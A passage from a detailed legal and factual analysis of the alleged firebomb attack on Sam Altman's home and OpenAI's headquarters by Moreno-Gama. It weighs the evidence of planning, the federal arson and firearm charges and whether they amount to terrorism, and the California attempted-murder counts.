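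PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone. Moreno-Gama's case doesn't fit that argument well. He had found a peaceful group, its moderators had warned him, and Stop AI had told him that talk of violence would get him banned, yet he allegedly still acted alone. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) held that the seeds of his radicalization "were visible to anyone paying attention", but when Mills asked him directly about killing Altman, he said no.

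The more useful disagreement is over how to give the warnings. Mowshowitz wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they believe it, but wants them to remain free to say that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Altman took a similar position hours after the fire. He wrote that fear about AI "is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Lozano and Oyekanmi reported.

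## The evidence of planning and the search for a possible helper

Three days after the fire, Matt Cobo of the FBI said at a press conference in San Francisco that the attack was "planned, targeted and extremely serious", the Associated Press reported. He also described a "dangerous and deliberate plan to bring violence to San Francisco", according to KPRC's *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026). His statements were unsworn, and officials had published little by then about how Moreno-Gama prepared. More has come out since, mostly about the last few days before the attack.

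The attack clearly took some planning. The Molotov cocktail had to be made beforehand, and police say that Moreno-Gama was also carrying more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a written explanation. It is harder to establish how long he prepared and whether anyone helped him.

### What prosecutors allege

Trevisan, the state prosecutor, gave the fullest account of the planning at the bail hearing in May. Courthouse News quoted her as saying that Moreno-Gama "planned for weeks" to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive to California, find Altman and his business, and buy kerosene. This was a lawyer's argument rather than evidence, and the published account mentions no dates, receipts or witnesses that she offered to support it. Judge Wine did accept that the planning was "lengthy" when he refused bail. The defense's reply, as reported, addressed medical records but not the timeline.

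Citing court documents, the San Francisco District Attorney alleged that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas with a knife, a gun and ammunition, and acquired "multiple containers of kerosene". Police or prosecutors presumably wrote those documents, so they are one side's account.

In the federal case, the agent, Villalobos, swore only that there was probable cause to believe Moreno-Gama had traveled from Texas to California. He gave no route, departure date or reason for the trip. The U.S. Attorney's Office told the press that, according to the complaint, Moreno-Gama traveled "in order to kill" Altman. That is a reasonable inference from the document he was carrying, but Villalobos didn't swear to it. The difference matters because if Moreno-Gama left Texas intending to kill Altman, he must have held that intention for days.

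| Alleged preparation | Where the allegation appears | Published evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel from Texas | FBI affidavit; district attorney's announcement | Hotel records from April 6 |
| Rented car | Argument in court | A night in Redding, which fits a car but doesn't prove one |
| Gun | District attorney's announcement; argument in court | A firearm in his hotel room |
| Ammunition | District attorney's announcement; argument in court | None |
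| Knife | District attorney's announcement | None |
| Kerosene | One jug in the affidavit; several containers in the announcement | Camera images from OpenAI's headquarters |
| Weeks of planning | Argument in court | None from before April 6 that shows preparation |

### The hotel records and the gun

The best-dated evidence comes from records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. Maxwell (2026) summarized the newspaper's findings for the local news site SFist in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. Moreno-Gama checked into the Union Square Plaza Hotel in downtown San Francisco on April 6. He spent the night of April 8 at a La Quinta Inn in Redding, in far northern California, and checked back into the San Francisco hotel on April 9. The attack came before dawn on April 10.

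The drive from Spring to San Francisco is about 1,900 miles, or roughly 28 hours without stops. If he drove it alone, he probably left Texas by April 5, at least five days before the attack, which makes a sudden impulse less likely. But five days is well short of "weeks", and hotel bookings can't show what he intended when he arrived. Someone could travel to San Francisco to protest against OpenAI and decide on violence only once there.

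Other records could establish when the preparation began. A rental company would have a record of when he booked a car. A licensed gun dealer has to record the date of each sale, though a private seller in Texas doesn't. If investigators have such records, the preliminary hearing would be a natural place for prosecutors to use them.

The night in Redding is the oddest part of the trail. The city is more than 200 miles north of San Francisco and isn't on any sensible route from Texas. According to Maxwell, the authorities have not said why Moreno-Gama went or what he did there. He may have been visiting someone, fetching something he needed or having second thoughts. His lawyers could also argue that he was unwell and travelling aimlessly. But his return probably helps the prosecution more, because he had left San Francisco and, by the prosecutors' account, came back and attacked Altman's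 home within a day.

Maxwell reported that police returned to the Union Square hotel on April 12 after a housekeeper found a firearm in a room registered to Moreno-Gama. This supports the district attorney's allegation about a gun and probably explains why Villalobos doesn't list one among the items officers took from Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters. Maxwell's summary omits the type of firearm, whether it was loaded, and whether the ammunition and knife were also in the room.

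It is also unclear whether officers had already searched the room. If they had, the defense could ask how they missed a gun. If they hadn't, hotel staff and perhaps others could have gone in during the two days after the arrest. Fingerprints or a purchase record would resolve most of these doubts.

The gun's location is a larger problem for one of Trevisan's claims. She told Judge Wine that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill the people in the house, or "to flush them out and kill them when they left the house". To kill them as they left, he would have needed a weapon at the scene, but the only gun in the published reports was found in a hotel more than a mile away. The FBI also says he fled after the throw, which doesn't fit a plan to wait for people to come out.

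The plan Trevisan described is still possible. Moreno-Gama could have meant to use the knife, or changed his mind once he saw the fire. He could also have had the gun with him at the house and left it at the hotel afterwards. The hotel is roughly on the way from Altman's neighborhood to OpenAI's headquarters, and the 83 minutes between the throw and his alleged arrival at the headquarters were long enough for a stop. The hotel's door-lock records might show whether he made one. Without evidence of that kind, the gun is decent evidence that he had prepared for serious violence, but poor evidence for that particular plan.

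None of the charges that prosecutors announced in April is about this gun. The federal count of possessing an "unregistered firearm" refers to an incendiary device, because the law counts destructive devices as firearms. Villalobos reported that Moreno-Gama had nothing listed in the federal firearms registry, but that registry is for weapons such as machine guns and bombs. Owners of ordinary pistols and rifles don't have to register them there, so the lack of a listing doesn't show whether he owned the gun in the hotel legally.

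### The woman who phoned the hotel

On April 8, the day Moreno-Gama went to Redding, a young woman phoned the Union Square hotel and asked for a late checkout on his behalf. Maxwell reported in June that San Francisco police were trying to identify her and that the call had led them to consider whether he was coordinating with someone else.

The call is a reasonable lead because it suggests that someone knew where Moreno-Gama was staying and was in touch with him two days before the attack. But it is weak evidence of a plot. People ask for late checkouts for many ordinary reasons, and friends, relatives and booking agents often call on a guest's behalf. Nothing in the request suggests that the caller knew about a Molotov cocktail. Her reported age is also presumably a hotel employee's guess from her voice.

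In California, a person who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if they know what the other person intends and mean to help carry it out. A conspiracy charge requires an agreement to commit the crime and at least one act to further it. That act can be harmless in itself, so a phone call to a hotel could qualify, but prosecutors would still have to prove the agreement.

Most of the other published evidence suggests that Moreno-Gama acted alone. The FBI's captions to the camera images describe only him, police arrested nobody else at the headquarters, and he wrote in the first person singular about having to "lead by example". He could still have had help beforehand. In April the district attorney's office left open whether he had made the Molotov cocktail himself or acquired it. If somebody else made it for him, that would be far stronger evidence of a helper than the phone call.

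Many American rental companies refuse drivers under 21, and Moreno-Gama was 20. If he did have a rented car, the contract would show whether he rented it himself or someone else signed for it.

It is unclear whether police ever identified the caller. The Chronicle obtained the records shortly before its June report, but investigators may have written them much earlier, so the search could have progressed before the public heard of it. ABC7 San Francisco's report on the July 8 hearing mentioned no second suspect. Even if the caller had no part in the attack, she could be an important witness. Someone who spoke to Moreno-Gama that week might be able to describe his state of mind, which both sides will argue about.

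Police also investigated a shooting near Altman's home early on April 12. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) attributes its headline claim to police, but the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) mentions only "possible shots fired" in the neighborhood. Officers arrested two other people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. According to KPRC, officials said they had no evidence linking the incident to Moreno-Gama. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that there was no indication anyone had targeted Altman's home.

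### The search in Spring

FBI agents searched Moreno-Gama's family home on the morning of April 13. They stayed for several hours, the Associated Press reported. The bureau's Houston office would only call it a "court-authorized law enforcement operation", but federal authorities confirmed that agents had executed a search warrant, according to KPRC. A local constable linked the operation to the San Francisco attack, according to ABC13's *Texas man charged after allegedly throwing explosive at OpenAI CEO's California home* (2026).

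To get a search warrant, agents have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime at the address. They don't have to suspect the residents, and officials have not publicly accused Moreno-Gama's parents of anything. Neighbors told ABC13 that they had only ever seen a middle-aged couple at the house, never a young adult. Court records confirm that he lived there, so he may just have kept to himself. The neighbors' account suggests that they would be poor witnesses to any preparation.

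Officials have not announced what the agents took. If Trevisan's "weeks" of planning took place, they were mostly in Texas, so the house is an obvious place to look for signs of them. A computer might hold early drafts of the document, searches for Altman's address or emails about a car. Villalobos swore to the affidavit on the day of the search, so it may not reflect anything the agents found. Cobo spoke that evening and could have known more, but he gave no details from the search in his published remarks.

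### One target or several

The evidence strongly supports Cobo's word "targeted" as it applies to Altman. The attacker chose Altman's property, Moreno-Gama allegedly then went to Altman's company, and he was carrying a letter addressed to Altman. Even in Trevisan's list of preparations, the only people he set out to find were Altman and those at his company.

The evidence that he planned to attack other executives is much weaker. It consists mainly of the names and addresses in the document, a list the district attorney alleges he brought from Texas. If he did, he had compiled it before he left, which is evidence that he was preparing something but doesn't show that he intended to visit the addresses himself.

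The gun, ammunition and spare incendiary devices he allegedly gathered would be useful for a series of attacks, but also for a single attack on Altman and OpenAI. He still had some of the devices when he reached OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly threatened to burn the building down, so he may have intended them for that. In their announcements, prosecutors did not allege that he had watched, contacted or traveled to the home of any other executive.

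The court has taken seriously the possibility that Moreno-Gama planned several attacks. At the first state hearing, the judge ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released, Bloomberg Government reported. But such an order is a precaution against future conduct, and a judge can make one without deciding that he had planned several attacks. Stronger evidence would be a step toward attacking a second person, such as a search for another executive's movements or a visit to another address on the list. He spent more than three days in California before the attack, and the public record of that time includes only two hotels and a phone call.

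## The federal charges and the question of terrorism

The two federal charges in the complaint concern property and possession of a weapon, and neither requires prosecutors to prove that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill anyone. His intentions could still add decades to a federal sentence, because a judge can weigh them after a conviction and the U.S. Attorney has said his office may treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

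### Attempted destruction of property

The more serious charge comes from section 844(i) of Title 18, the main federal criminal code. It applies to anyone who "maliciously damages or destroys, or attempts to damage or destroy" certain property by fire or an explosive. The sentence is 5 to 20 years in prison, and would have been 7 to 40 years if anyone had been hurt. Although the title of the charge mentions only explosives, the section also covers fire, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a Molotov cocktail explodes.

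Federal courts generally read "maliciously" as covering a person who intends the damage, or who knows that it is likely and goes ahead anyway. The standard for attempt is stricter. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant intended to burn or blow up the property and took a substantial step toward doing it, beyond thinking or preparing.

What Moreno-Gama allegedly carried, did and said at OpenAI's headquarters makes a strong case for an attempt, even though he lit nothing there. Hitting the doors with a chair wouldn't be enough alone, since a chair is neither fire nor an explosive, but it suggests he was trying to get inside.

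At the house, fire reached the top of the gate, so prosecutors could in principle have charged completed damage. Villalobos charged only an attempt, in a single count that covers both the house and the headquarters. This may just be caution, since an attempt is easier to prove than a completed crime. But the house also presents a legal problem that the headquarters doesn't.

### Was the house "used in interstate commerce"?

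Congress has no general power to punish arson. It passed section 844(i) under its power to regulate commerce between the states, so the section covers only property used in interstate or foreign commerce, or in an activity that affects that commerce.

The Supreme Court first read that requirement broadly. In *Russell v. United States* (1985), a Chicago landlord had tried to set fire to an apartment building he rented out. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its brief that he had used the building in activities affecting interstate commerce. The justices agreed unanimously, because renting out property is a business. They added that Congress might not have meant to cover every private home.

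*Jones v. United States* (2000) settled that point on very similar facts. Dewey Jones threw a Molotov cocktail through the window of his cousin's house in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Nobody was injured, but the fire badly damaged the house, and a federal court sentenced Jones to 35 years in prison. The government argued that the cousin "used" the house in interstate commerce because it secured a mortgage from an Oklahoma lender, was insured by a Wisconsin company, and received gas from outside Indiana.

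All nine justices rejected this and held that the section doesn't reach an owner-occupied home that isn't used for any commercial purpose. Justice Ginsburg wrote that an owner has to actively use a building for a commercial purpose, and a passive connection to commerce isn't enough. Almost every building in the country has a mortgage, insurance or a gas supply, so the government's reading would have made nearly every arson a federal crime.

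If Altman's family used the two houses only as a home, prosecutors probably can't convict Moreno-Gama under this section for the gate fire. Altman's wealth and job don't change how the houses are used. Prosecutors could argue that he also works there, but most executives take calls at home, and counting that as business use would bring back much of what the Court rejected. They would have a stronger case if he had a dedicated office there and regularly held business meetings in it.

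The prosecution would have a stronger case if the burned gate belonged to a house where the family didn't live. *Russell* would probably cover the house if a tenant was paying rent, but the answer would be less clear if Altman's security staff used it as a base.

The interstate commerce requirement is much easier to meet for the headquarters, because it is a company's place of business. Villalobos swore that OpenAI "operates in interstate and foreign commerce" but made no similar statement about either house. Whoever drafted the affidavit may well have had *Jones* in mind. The arson charge is therefore strongest for the headquarters, even though nothing burned there.

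News coverage of the hearings through July doesn't mention either side raising *Jones*. The issue depends on how Altman used the houses, and judges usually leave such questions until the prosecution has presented its evidence at trial. The defense could then ask the judge to acquit on the part of the charge that concerns the house, or to tell jurors that they must agree on which property Moreno-Gama tried to burn. Winning that argument wouldn't end the federal case, because prosecutors could still rely on the part of the charge that concerns the headquarters. They would probably try to use the fire at the gate as evidence that he meant what he said at the headquarters.

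### The "firearm" is the Molotov cocktail

The other charge avoids the commerce problem because the law behind it rests on Congress's power to tax. Section 5861(d) of Title 26, the tax code, makes it a crime to possess certain weapons without registering them. The charge concerns an incendiary device, not the gun from the hotel, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years, with no minimum.

Prosecutors must prove that Moreno-Gama knowingly had the device, that it met the legal definition and that he hadn't registered it. Under *Staples v. United States* (1994), they must also prove that he knew of the features that bring the device within the law. The defendant in *Staples* said he hadn't known that his rifle could fire automatically. Anyone who lights and throws a Molotov cocktail would struggle to make a similar argument. Under a 1971 Supreme Court decision about hand grenades, prosecutors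 don't have to prove that Moreno-Gama knew about the registration rule.

Possession is probably the easier federal charge to prove. Police say Moreno-Gama had incendiary devices with him when they arrested him, so a jury could convict him of possessing them even if it doubted that he was the man at Altman's gate. His lawyers could question whether the items were finished weapons. The legal definition also covers a set of parts intended for making one, but his lawyers could dispute a jug of kerosene and a lighter more easily than a complete device.

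### Why there is no federal attempted murder charge

The U.S. Attorney's Office said publicly that Moreno-Gama came to San Francisco to kill Altman, but it did not charge him with attempted murder, which is ordinarily a state crime. The federal law against it mostly applies in places such as military bases and ships at sea.

Federal prosecutors can sometimes bring charges over an attack on a private citizen because the attacker traveled between states. The federal stalking law covers someone who crosses a state line intending to kill a person and then does something that puts that person in reasonable fear of death. Luigi Mangione, for example, faces a federal stalking case while New York tries him for the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mangione's Federal Trial Over Thompson Murder Moved to 2027* (2026).

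That charge would fit the government's account of Moreno-Gama's trip from Texas fairly well. It would carry up to ten years in prison if he used a dangerous weapon and nobody was seriously hurt. But prosecutors would have to prove what he intended when he crossed the state line, and Villalobos swore only that Moreno-Gama traveled.

Other federal laws could carry heavier sentences or cover different parts of the alleged plan:

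- Section 2332a of Title 18 punishes the use of a "weapon of mass destruction" with up to life in prison. Despite the name, it covers ordinary destructive devices, so a Molotov cocktail can qualify. An attacker's travel between states can supply the link to commerce, which would avoid the problem in *Jones*.
- Section 844(d), in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes taking an explosive across state lines while knowing or intending that someone will use it to commit certain harms. Prosecutors would need to show that he brought a device from Texas. In Courthouse News' account of the bail hearing, the state prosecutor, Trevisan, didn't say where he bought the kerosene.
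- Section 924(c) adds at least 30 years for using a destructive device during a federal "crime of violence". It accounted for most of Dewey Jones's sentence. The federal appeals court for California ruled in 2022 that section 844(i) is not a crime of violence, because a person can break it by burning his own building, as in *Russell*. Prosecutors would therefore need a different underlying crime.

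The April complaint included none of these. It only had to justify holding Moreno-Gama, and California had already charged him with attempted murder. Ward, his lawyer in the state case, told Bloomberg Government that the case was "a property crime at best". She was disputing the attempted murder charges, but the phrase fairly describes the federal arson charge.

### What officials have said about terrorism

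On April 13, U.S. Attorney Missakian said that the investigation was just beginning and that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Fox News quoted him saying almost the same thing aloud that day.

Some of the coverage soon left out the condition. Bloomberg Government reported that Missakian had said the attack "was being treated as" domestic terrorism. KPRC opened its report with the same claim and gave the condition much further down. ABC13's report that federal agents were investigating the attack as domestic terrorism was consistent with Missakian's statement. The FBI opens investigations on suspicion, and Villalobos was assigned to domestic terrorism cases, but neither fact means that the government had decided what Moreno-Gama's purpose was.

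Straight Arrow News' *What is domestic terrorism, and is it an official charge?* explains that Congress has defined domestic terrorism but has not made it a crime in itself, although some states have. There is therefore no federal domestic terrorism charge, though Fox News also wrote that the investigation could lead to "a domestic terrorism charge". Federal prosecutors instead charge the underlying acts, such as arson, and can sometimes add related offenses like giving material support to terrorists. In December 2025 a federal grand jury in California charged four members of an anti-government group with terrorism felonies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025).

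The Justice Department has applied the word "terrorism" to attacks on companies. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in March 2025 three people faced charges carrying 5 to 20 years in prison over attacks on Tesla property, some involving Molotov cocktails, and that Attorney General Pam Bondi called the attacks a "wave of domestic terrorism". A month later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) listed a Kansas City case under the topic "Domestic Terrorism". In that case, a fire damaged two charging stations and two Tesla trucks with sale prices of over $100,000 each. A lawyer from the department's Counterterrorism Section joined the Kansas City prosecution, whereas Missakian's announcement in the Moreno-Gama case named only a local prosecutor, Alexis James.

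The department's leadership had also made domestic terrorism a priority. In *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, Bondi (2025) wrote to every federal prosecutor about carrying out a presidential order on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. The order was partly about "sophisticated, organized campaigns", which doesn't fit what is publicly known about Moreno-Gama well. Given the department's priorities, Missakian's conditional wording was fairly careful.

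### Does the attack fit the definitions?

Section 2331(5) of Title 18 defines domestic terrorism as a crime that is dangerous to human life, takes place mainly in the United States and appears to have one of three purposes:

- to intimidate or coerce a civilian population
- to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion
- to affect what a government does by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping

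The danger to life is probably the easiest part to show. Someone threw a burning device at a residential property at night, while a guard was allegedly there. The defense can point out that it burned only the top of a gate. Officials still hadn't said by early May whether Altman was at home, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). But the definition requires that the act be dangerous, which it can be even if no one is hurt.

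Moreno-Gama arguably wanted to intimidate a civilian population. The document police say he carried combined a "last warning" with a list of executives and investors, which looks like an attempt to frighten them into stopping their work. But a few dozen executives are arguably not a "population", which more naturally means the public or a large part of it. He also seems to have emailed the document to people at his former college. If he never sent it to the people it named, he may have been trying to explain himself or inspire others more than to frighten the industry.

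An intent to influence government is harder to establish. Moreno-Gama wanted governments to act, since in his February essay he called for treaties and an end to AI research, which only governments could enforce. Prosecutors could argue that he turned to violence to force governments to adopt policies he had failed to win peacefully. Their claim that he asked others to join a movement would support that argument, if the full document confirms it.

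A person can want a policy and commit a violent crime without committing the crime *to get* the policy. In the published fragments, Moreno-Gama addresses Altman and writes about the industry but doesn't demand anything of a government. If he attacked Altman to stop OpenAI or to punish him, that purpose would be directed at a company rather than a government. His January remark to the podcast host Andy Mills that killing Altman wouldn't make much difference also fits poorly with a plan to influence governments, though he may have changed his mind later.

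The third purpose adds little. A successful attack might count as an assassination because Altman is prominent, but prosecutors would still need to show that Moreno-Gama meant to affect a government's conduct.

The definition that affects sentencing is narrower. Under section 2332b(g)(5), a "federal crime of terrorism" must be a listed offense and must be "calculated" to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against government conduct. The list includes section 844(i) but not the unregistered firearm charge. Frightening AI executives would not be enough to meet this definition.

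Jessica Reznicek's case is the closest guide to how a court might treat an attack on a company. She damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline in Iowa and pleaded guilty in 2021. She argued that she had targeted a private business, but the judge found that she had also wanted to influence the government, and treated the crime as terrorism. The appeals court didn't decide whether this finding was right, because the judge had said she would have given the same sentence without it. Reznicek had publicly criticized officials for failing to stop the pipeline. Prosecutors would need similar evidence that Moreno-Gama wanted to influence the government, and the parts of the document published so far contain none.

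### How much a terrorism finding could add

Federal judges start with the sentencing guidelines, which rate the seriousness of the crime on a scale of 43 levels and place the defendant's record in one of six categories. A table converts the level and category into a sentencing range in months. Guideline 3A1.4 applies to any felony that "involved, or was intended to promote, a federal crime of terrorism". It raises the level by 12, to at least 32, and moves the defendant to category VI, for the longest criminal records, even if he has never been arrested.

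Because of the words "intended to promote," the adjustment could also apply to the firearm charge if a judge found that Moreno-Gama possessed the devices to commit a terrorist arson.

The arson guideline starts at level 24 for a defendant who tries to destroy a home or knowingly creates a substantial risk of death. But if the defendant meant to kill, the judge applies the attempted murder guideline, which starts at level 33 for a premeditated attempt. The government's claim that Moreno-Gama came to kill Altman could therefore more than double the recommended sentence, even without a federal attempted murder charge.

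These are simplified ranges for a defendant with no criminal record who is convicted of both federal charges at trial. The last column applies the five-year minimum and the combined maximum of 30 years.

| What the judge finds | Level and category | Guideline range in months | Range within the legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent to kill, no terrorism | 24, I | 51–63 | 60–63 |
| Intent to kill, no terrorism | 33, I | 135–168 | 135–168 |
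| Terrorism, no intent to kill | 36, VI | 324–405 | 324–360 |
| Intent to kill and terrorism | 43, VI | Life | 360 |

In the simplest case, a terrorism finding would raise the recommended sentence from about five years to between 27 and 30 years. A guilty plea usually lowers the offense level by three, which in the third row would still leave a range of 235 to 293 months (about 20 to 24 years).

A judge could decide on the adjustment without a jury, because it doesn't raise the legal maximum for either crime. The appeals court for California held in 2024 that judges need only find such facts more likely than not, even when those facts add many years to a sentence. This is a low standard for a finding with such a large effect, but both sides could present evidence about Moreno-Gama's purpose, including any evidence of psychosis.

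The Sentencing Commission's older commentary also suggested longer sentences for some crimes meant to intimidate civilians. The commission removed most such provisions from its manual in November 2025, though a judge may still consider the same facts. If Moreno-Gama is convicted, the court would normally use the manual in force when he is sentenced.

Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, and they often sentence below the recommended range when this adjustment applies. It raised Reznicek's range from roughly three or four years to between 17 and 20, and the judge gave her eight. Prosecutors can also drop the adjustment. After a Molotov cocktail attack on an empty police car in New York in 2020, they planned to seek it against two lawyers, then dropped it in a new plea deal. One lawyer received 15 months and the other a year and a day.

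### Whether a grand jury has indicted him

Published reports through July 8 don't mention a federal indictment. They don't rule one out either.

Federal law gives prosecutors 30 days from an arrest on federal charges to obtain an indictment. Counting from Moreno-Gama's first federal appearance on May 1, the deadline would have fallen around the end of May, but judges can extend it, and defense lawyers often agree to extensions. ABC7 San Francisco, covering the state hearing on July 8, reported that he still faced both federal and local charges. So either a grand jury had indicted him with little publicity, or the lawyers had arranged more time.

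No published federal charge alleges terrorism. An indictment might not mention it either, because prosecutors can wait until sentencing to ask for the terrorism adjustment. The wording of the arson count would be more informative. If it covered only the headquarters, or described a business use for one of the houses, that would suggest prosecutors saw *Jones* as an obstacle to charging arson of a home. A charge of interstate stalking or of using a weapon of mass destruction would let them prosecute the attack on the house even if Altman used it only as a home.

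## The California charges and the dispute over attempted murder

California can punish the burning of a private home without any link to interstate commerce, so state prosecutors avoid the problem that Altman's houses create in the federal case. Their main difficulty is proving that Moreno-Gama meant to kill someone, which three of the state charges require, including the only ones that can bring a life sentence.

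### The eleven charges

The San Francisco District Attorney announced eleven charges in April, eight over the attack on the house and three over the events at OpenAI's headquarters. The sentences in this table come from California's Penal Code. Where the code lists three possible terms for a crime, a judge can normally impose the longest only if jurors find facts that make the crime worse than usual.

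| Place | Charge | Section | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Attempted murder of Altman | 664/187 | 5, 7 or 9 years; life with the possibility of parole if premeditated |
| House | Attempted murder of a security guard | 664/187 | 5, 7 or 9 years; life with the possibility of parole if premeditated |
| House | Exploding or igniting a destructive device with intent to murder | 18745 | Life with the possibility of parole |
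| House | Possessing a destructive device with intent to injure | 18740 | 3, 5 or 7 years |
| House | Possessing a destructive device in a public place | 18715(a) | 2, 4 or 6 years |
| House | Attempted arson | 455(a) | 16 months, 2 or 3 years |
| House | Arson of a gate | 451(d) | 16 months, 2 or 3 years |
| House | Possessing an incendiary device | 453(a) | Up to 1 year in jail, or 16 months, 2 or 3 years |
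| Headquarters | Attempted arson of an occupied building | 455(a) | 16 months, 2 or 3 years |
| Headquarters | Possessing a flammable substance | 453(a) | Up to 1 year in jail, or 16 months, 2 or 3 years |
| Headquarters | Attempted criminal threats | 664/422 | Up to 18 months |

Prosecutors also allege that he personally used an incendiary device in both attempted murders, which can lengthen the sentence.

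Some reports mention only eight charges because they count just those over the attack on Altman's home. Courthouse News, for example, wrote in May that Moreno-Gama faced eight state charges over that attack, and listed the other three in the next paragraph.

On the day of the arrest, the jail booked Moreno-Gama for criminal threats and for exploding a device with intent to injure, according to Mission Local. Prosecutors reduced the first charge to attempted criminal threats and changed the intent in the second to murder. In California a criminal threat is complete only if it puts the listener in lasting fear, and guards who had just stopped him may not have been afraid for long. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 460. Attempt Other Than Attempted Murder* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, requires proof only that the defendant intended the crime and took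 a direct step toward it.

The attempted arson charge at the headquarters also looks fairly easy to prove, even though nothing burned there. Section 455 covers acts "preliminary" to setting a fire, so carrying kerosene to the doors and hitting them with a chair is probably enough if jurors believe he wanted to burn the building.

Prosecutors don't seem to have added or dropped any charges between April and July. When ABC7 San Francisco covered the July 8 hearing, Moreno-Gama still faced attempted murder charges, and the report mentioned no changes. The preliminary hearing could change the charges, because the judge can dismiss any that the evidence doesn't support and prosecutors can add others that it does.

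### What attempted murder requires

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 600. Attempted Murder* (2025), prosecutors must prove that the defendant took a "direct but ineffective step" toward killing another person and that he intended to kill that person. A direct step goes beyond preparation and puts the plan into action. "Ineffective" means the victim survived. Throwing a lit Molotov cocktail at someone's house would be enough if he threw it in order to kill, but buying kerosene or driving from Texas wouldn't be.

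Attempted murder has a stricter intent requirement than murder. Someone who sets fire to an occupied house without caring whether anybody dies can be guilty of murder if somebody does. If everyone survives, the same indifference isn't enough for attempted murder. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, explains the equivalent federal rule this way in the notes to its jury instructions, and California's rule is the same. The requirement is stricter because someone who is merely willing to risk a death isn't trying to cause one.

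This limits how much the danger of the fire helps prosecutors. Trevisan's remark that it was "frankly luck" that nobody got hurt may well be true, but it describes the risk Moreno-Gama created rather than what he wanted.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that Altman was at home. In California, a man who shoots into an empty bed, believing his target is asleep in it, can still be guilty of attempted murder. Officials haven't said where Altman was that night, but his absence would seriously weaken the attempted murder charge only if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama knew he was away.

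### The count for Altman

The document is the core of this count, because its words suggest that Moreno-Gama wanted Altman dead and expected the attack to kill him.

The choice of target is the next best evidence of intent to kill. Moreno-Gama allegedly went first to a home, where he could expect to find people. If he had wanted only to protest or destroy OpenAI's property, he could have gone straight to its headquarters, which would have been nearly empty before dawn. The hour is weaker evidence than the district attorney suggests. People asleep at 3:37 a.m. are slow to escape a fire, but a vandal would choose the same hour to avoid witnesses.

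The defense can point out that he allegedly did much less at the house than he could have done. Published accounts say he threw one device, which started a fire on top of a gate, and quickly fled. Police say he still had other incendiary devices and kerosene when they arrested him. If he had them at the house, he left without using them. A man determined to kill Altman might have thrown a second device or tried to get closer to the building.

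But Moreno-Gama may have been saving the other devices for the headquarters, or have run because he saw a guard or a camera. He may also have thrown badly, and the law doesn't excuse an attempt for being incompetent.

On the published evidence, the document is probably a better guide than the damage to the gate to whether Moreno-Gama intended to kill. The damage depended on aim and luck, whereas the document states his purpose. A conviction for attempted murder is quite plausible unless the defense can explain the writing. The defense would most likely argue that he was psychotic when he wrote it, and could also argue that he lost his nerve before the throw.

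### The count for the security guard

The second attempted murder count concerns the guard. Under California law, if someone tries to kill one person and kills another instead, his intent transfers to the person killed and he is guilty of murder. The state Supreme Court has refused to apply that rule to attempted murder, so even if prosecutors prove that Moreno-Gama intended to kill Altman, they must separately prove that he intended to kill the guard.

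The published fragments of the document don't mention a guard, and officials haven't said publicly that Moreno-Gama knew one was there. That leaves prosecutors with two main arguments.

Prosecutors could argue that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill whoever was inside the house. The district attorney alleges that he meant to murder Altman "and anyone in the house at the time". In *People v. Stone* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that someone who fires into a group, meaning to kill one of them, can be guilty of attempted murder even without a particular victim in mind. Guards at the headquarters reported that Moreno-Gama threatened to kill anyone inside, which gives this argument some support. But he allegedly made that threat more than an hour later and about a different building, and the letter he was carrying was addressed to Altman alone.

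The number of counts is also a little hard to reconcile with this theory. If he meant to kill everyone in the house, prosecutors could have charged a count for each person there, but they charged two. Perhaps nobody else was at home, but prosecutors haven't explained the number.

The other argument is the "kill zone" theory, which applies when someone tries to ensure one person's death by killing everyone around them. The usual example is a bomber who destroys an airliner to kill one passenger. He intends to kill all the passengers, even if he has nothing against the others.

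In *People v. Canizales*, a unanimous California Supreme Court sharply narrowed the theory (Cantil-Sakauye, 2019). The case came from a gang shooting at a street party. A gunman fired five shots from at least 100 feet away at a rival who was standing with a friend. He missed both and killed a bystander. A jury convicted him and another man of attempting to murder the friend as well as the rival.

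The court reversed the conviction for the friend. It held that jurors may use the theory only if they find two things:

- The only reasonable inference from the attack is that the defendant meant to create a zone of fatal harm around his main target, in which he intended to kill everyone present.
- The other alleged victim was inside that zone.

According to Criminal Legal News's summary of the ruling, the shooting failed this test because the gunman fired few shots, from a distance and in an open area. *Shocks* (Hoffstadt, 2019), an article by a California appeals court justice, explains that the court was correcting some trial judges who had offered jurors the theory in cases where the defendant had knowingly ignored a risk to bystanders, which is different from intending to kill them.

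Courts have applied the new test strictly. An appeals court found the evidence too weak in *In re Rayford*, a case about shots fired at people outside a house (Justia). In 2023 the state's Supreme Court, in an opinion by Corrigan, reached the same result in *People v. Mumin*, where a man had shot at police officers through a door. The court had warned in *Canizales* that the theory would fit "relatively few cases" (quoted in *People v. Gonzalez*, vLex).

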